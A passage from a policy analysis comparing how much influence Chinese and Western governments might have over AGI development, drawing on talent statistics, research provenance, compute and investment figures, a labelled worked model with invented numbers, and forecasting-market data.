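The NeurIPS figures come from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, which continues MacroPolo's study. Its researchers used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. The study puts the 2022 shares at 27 per cent working in China and 46 per cent in the United States (MacroPolo's own figures were 28 and 42), so China has since overtaken the United States. With a sample this large, chance would shift the 2025 shares by only about one percentage point.

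MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* records both the country where an author works and the country where the employer is headquartered, because the author's location alone does not establish which government has power over the employer. A researcher at Tencent's American office is counted under the United States by workplace and under China by headquarters.

Work on popular subjects also gets more citations. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that research in mainland China is the most concentrated on hot topics, while American research covers a wider range. If AGI depends on an idea that few people are working on now, that breadth could matter more than a lead in citations.

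Leadership of joint projects may be a better sign of who sets the direction of research. Wu, Esposito and Evans (2025), in *PNAS*, used machine learning to identify who conceived, designed or supervised the work in nearly 6 million papers with authors in two countries. In teams from China and the United States, the share of leaders based in China rose from 30 per cent in 2010 to 45 per cent in 2023. These figures cover all of science, but Wu and colleagues expect China to reach parity in AI before 2030.

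The best collection of AGI papers still seems to be the 850 Chinese ones that CSET chose by hand, and nobody has made an American equivalent. Sixty-six of the Chinese papers also list an American affiliation. The University of California, Los Angeles, appears 28 times, which CSET attributes to Zhu Songchun's 18 years running a research centre there.

Papers are a poor guide to the labs most likely to build AGI. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but they contributed only six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 17 in 2021. A company that stops publishing its methods drops out of publication rankings, however influential it is. That may partly explain why the top institution for NeurIPS authors was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025.

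### Where the methods in frontier models come from

Tracing the methods used in leading models shows more directly what shaped them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

Barnett's table lists the country and type of organisation behind each innovation. An American company developed the transformer, the basic design of both models. Both also use rotary position embedding, which a Chinese company published in 2021 and which helps a model take account of how far apart words are. Academics in Britain developed RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a model at a manageable size.

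A catalogue like this shows where research from one country has already influenced work in another, which a count of labs can't do. But it can't cover methods that closed labs keep secret, and Barnett's leaves out later stages of training, where DeepSeek made its best-known contribution. A simple tally would also count a small efficiency gain as equal to the transformer. The main limitation is that a catalogue measures the influence of researchers rather than governments. Chinese researchers developed rotary position embedding, but Beijing has no say in what Meta does with it.

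It is unclear how closely new methods depend on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most notable innovations came from labs with the most compute, such as OpenAI and Google. Barnett estimates, however, that developing the transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single Nvidia H100 at full speed could do in about 11 hours. He doubts that limits on compute alone would slow innovation dramatically. These findings are compatible, because rich labs can also pay for the best researchers. But the compute needed for the more compute-intensive innovations doubles every year, so innovation may be becoming more dependent on compute.

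### Compute, money and results

Compute and money limit what a lab can attempt, so they help in judging what it might do next. Simply counting data centres is nearly worthless for this, because a small site counts the same as a giant one. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, but it also lists more in both Germany and Britain than in China. Estimates of capacity, such as Epoch AI's study of Horinger, are much better.

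*Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) cites an AI Index figure showing a 23-fold American advantage in investment. If that figure covers only private investment, it omits much of the state money that Chinese companies receive. It also doesn't measure how well each side spends its money.

Model performance shows what a lab has achieved with its resources. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Epoch AI used its own index of general capability and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A gap in months is easier to track over time than a difference in scores.

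Some organisations combine many measures into one score. Liu Yin's *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (2026) describes an index from a Chinese state institute that rates 46 countries on 41 indicators. The index gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. The gap has shrunk by about two points a year since 2023. At that rate, China would draw level in about nine years.

An official at the institute said that China still trailed in original basic research, high-performance computing and highly cited conference papers. This is somewhat credible, because a state body has little reason to understate China's position. But the total also depends on patents per head, open-source activity and international cooperation, so it is a poor measure of progress towards AGI, though it may be a fair measure of a country's AI sector as a whole.

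### Power over labs and the values in their models

Government control needs a separate measure. One approach would be to list every known government attempt to stop or redirect a lab and record whether the lab complied. The list would include the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models and the Pentagon's failed attempt to make the company accept its terms in the United States, and the order to reverse the sale of Manus in China.

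A list of disputes between governments and labs would understate the power of a government that rarely meets resistance, and few of those disputes are public. A lab that expects to lose any dispute will often comply before officials issue an order, so very strong control may leave little evidence. A government can also stop a lab more easily than steer it, because a ban requires only a written order, while changing how a model learns requires people who understand the training.

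Testers could measure the values trained into widely used models by asking each model the same questions, comparing its answers with each government's positions, and weighting the results by how much the model is used. CAISI's tests of Chinese government narratives already provide some of the questions. Weighting by use matters because apps that run on Chinese AI are among the most popular in the world, according to ChinaFile. This measure would capture influence on people who don't know where their model came from. But a chatbot's answers about Taiwan may reveal little about how an AGI would act when nobody has asked it a question. Many of a model's values also come from its developer's choices rather than a government's.

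### A worked model with invented numbers

A simple model combines the size of each side's effort with the strength of its government's hold:

State influence = its labs' share of the frontier × degree of state control

The numbers in this example are invented. Western labs do 80 per cent of frontier work, and Western governments determine 10 per cent of what matters about it. Chinese labs do the other 20 per cent, and Beijing determines 50 per cent of what matters about that work.

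- Western states: 80% × 10% = 8%
- Chinese state: 20% × 50% = 10%

The Chinese state has more influence than all Western states together, although Western labs do four times as much of the work. Goertzel could therefore have been right about the labs in 2020 without answering Bowery's worry about the CCP. The Chinese and Western states' shares add up to only 18 per cent, and companies, researchers and others determine the remaining 82 per cent. This fits the view of the third group of writers, who think neither side's governments will decide the matter.

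To find the break-even point, let *s* stand for share and *c* for control. The two sides are equal when *s*(China) × *c*(China) = *s*(West) × *c*(West), which gives:

*c*(China) / *c*(West) = *s*(West) / *s*(China) = 80 / 20 = 4

If China's frontier is a quarter the size of the West's, Beijing needs four times as much control to match Western governments' influence, or 40 per cent if they have 10 per cent. If Beijing has 50 per cent control and Western governments have 10 per cent, the two sides have equal influence when China's share of the frontier is 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17 per cent.

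How much control Beijing needs over its labs to match Washington's influence depends heavily on how the frontier is measured. Against the United States alone, if the measure is notable models (50 American to 30 Chinese), Beijing needs 1.7 times as much control over its labs as Washington has over its own. If it is NeurIPS authors (34 to 41), Beijing needs only 0.8 times as much. If it is investment (23 to 1), Beijing needs 23 times as much, which is impossible if Washington controls more than about 4 per cent of what its labs do. The choice of measure can therefore decide the result before anyone has examined how much control either government has.

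The model leaves out several things that could reverse its result:

- **Influence across borders.** If American chip controls determined 10 per cent of what Chinese labs do, Western states would gain another 20% × 10% = 2%. The two sides would be level at 10 per cent.
- **Disagreement among Western states.** The 8 per cent is a sum. If Washington and Brussels want opposite things, part of it cancels out.
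- **Changes in control.** A lab on the verge of AGI would attract far more attention from its government than an ordinary lab does, so today's level of control may be a poor guide.
- **A first-mover effect.** Hannas and colleagues note that China's 2017 plan aims for a first-mover advantage, which in AI could mean an ever-widening gap, because AI may be able to produce better versions of itself. In that case, the chance of being first matters and shares do not.

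The first-mover effect changes the numbers most. Chinese labs could do 20 per cent of frontier work but have only a 5 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. Replacing each side's share of the work with its chance of reaching AGI first gives Beijing an influence of 5% × 50% = 2.5% and Western states an influence of 95% × 10% = 9.5%.

### Forecasts of who will be first

There seems to be no large, current forecast of which country will build AGI first. The closest substitutes are about developers or economic growth.

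| Question | Date of figures | Forecasters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will develop the first AGI? | Second half of 2025 | 61 | Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2%, Anthropic 18.2% |
| Will the group that develops it be part of a for-profit corporation? | Around mid-2026 | 129 | 87% |
| Will that group be part of a government project? | Around mid-2026 | 97 | 11% |
| Which country will first have transformative economic growth from AI? | Late 2025 | About 24 | United States 38%, China 22% |

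The developer forecast comes from *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters gave the three named companies, all American, a combined 74 per cent chance. The remaining 26 per cent covers every other developer, including Meta and xAI, so it is the most the forecasters could have given Chinese labs. That is still above the 17 per cent at which Beijing would have equal influence under the invented levels of control, so the forecast does not rule out greater influence for the Chinese state, even if being first is all that matters.

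The questions about corporations and government projects are also from Metaculus, where forecasters seem to expect a company to build AGI. But a government can still have strong control over a company, and neither question covers which government would be involved.

*Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* is a small prediction market on economic growth. A country wins if its real economic output grows at an annualised rate above 30 per cent for at least one quarter. The winner could be a small economy that imported its AI, so the market is weak evidence about who will build AGI.

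A useful forecast by country would need much stricter wording. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, which had a deadline of 31 July 2026, is a good example. It excluded officials' casual remarks, claims of "superintelligence" and acknowledgements that another country had AGI. But it measures government announcements, and a government might announce AGI early for prestige or hide it for security.

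### Findings that would change the answer

Evidence about labs should be kept separate from evidence about governments, because a Chinese lab can gain influence while the Chinese government's control over it weakens. The thresholds and dates below are judgements, except for the dates of scheduled events.

| Finding | Whose influence it would raise | When it could be known |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model leads a major general leaderboard for three months | Chinese labs | Any quarter |
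| A Chinese lab trains a model within six months of the frontier entirely on Chinese chips | Chinese labs, at the expense of American chip controls | During 2027 |
| A share prospectus gives a state investor a veto over DeepSeek's research | Chinese state | 2027, if the rumoured listing happens |
| Beijing stops a lab from publishing a frontier model it had planned to release | Chinese state | Within months of the next major open release |
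| The Chinese lag exceeds 12 months on CAISI's or Epoch AI's scale | Western labs, and the American state if chip controls are the cause | Late 2027 |
| Congress lets an agency block the release of a frontier model | American state | 2027 at the earliest |
| The American or Chinese government starts a national AGI project | The state that starts it | Metaculus' median is February 2028, from 91 forecasters |
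| A lab openly refuses its government's demand and keeps control of its best model | Companies | Unpredictable |
| Independent testers agree that one lab has AGI, and no lab elsewhere matches it within a year | The country of that lab | A year after the testers agree |

A Chinese model taking the lead on a leaderboard would be the easiest finding to check. State of AI treats this as the open question about Chinese models, and adds that the lead would have to last long enough to change how the market sees them. It would be only moderate evidence, since labs can tune a model to a leaderboard and may be holding back stronger models.

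Moonshot's next release could be an early sign of whether the November 2026 chip rule is working. The company usually leaves about six months between releases, so a successor to Kimi K3 should appear in about January 2027. If the rule doubles that gap, the successor would appear in July or later. One late model could have many causes, but similar delays at DeepSeek and Z.ai would be harder to explain without the rule.

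Evidence about state control will probably take longer to emerge, because officials can make their demands in private. Former employees may be the best source, but China's travel limits make them harder to reach.
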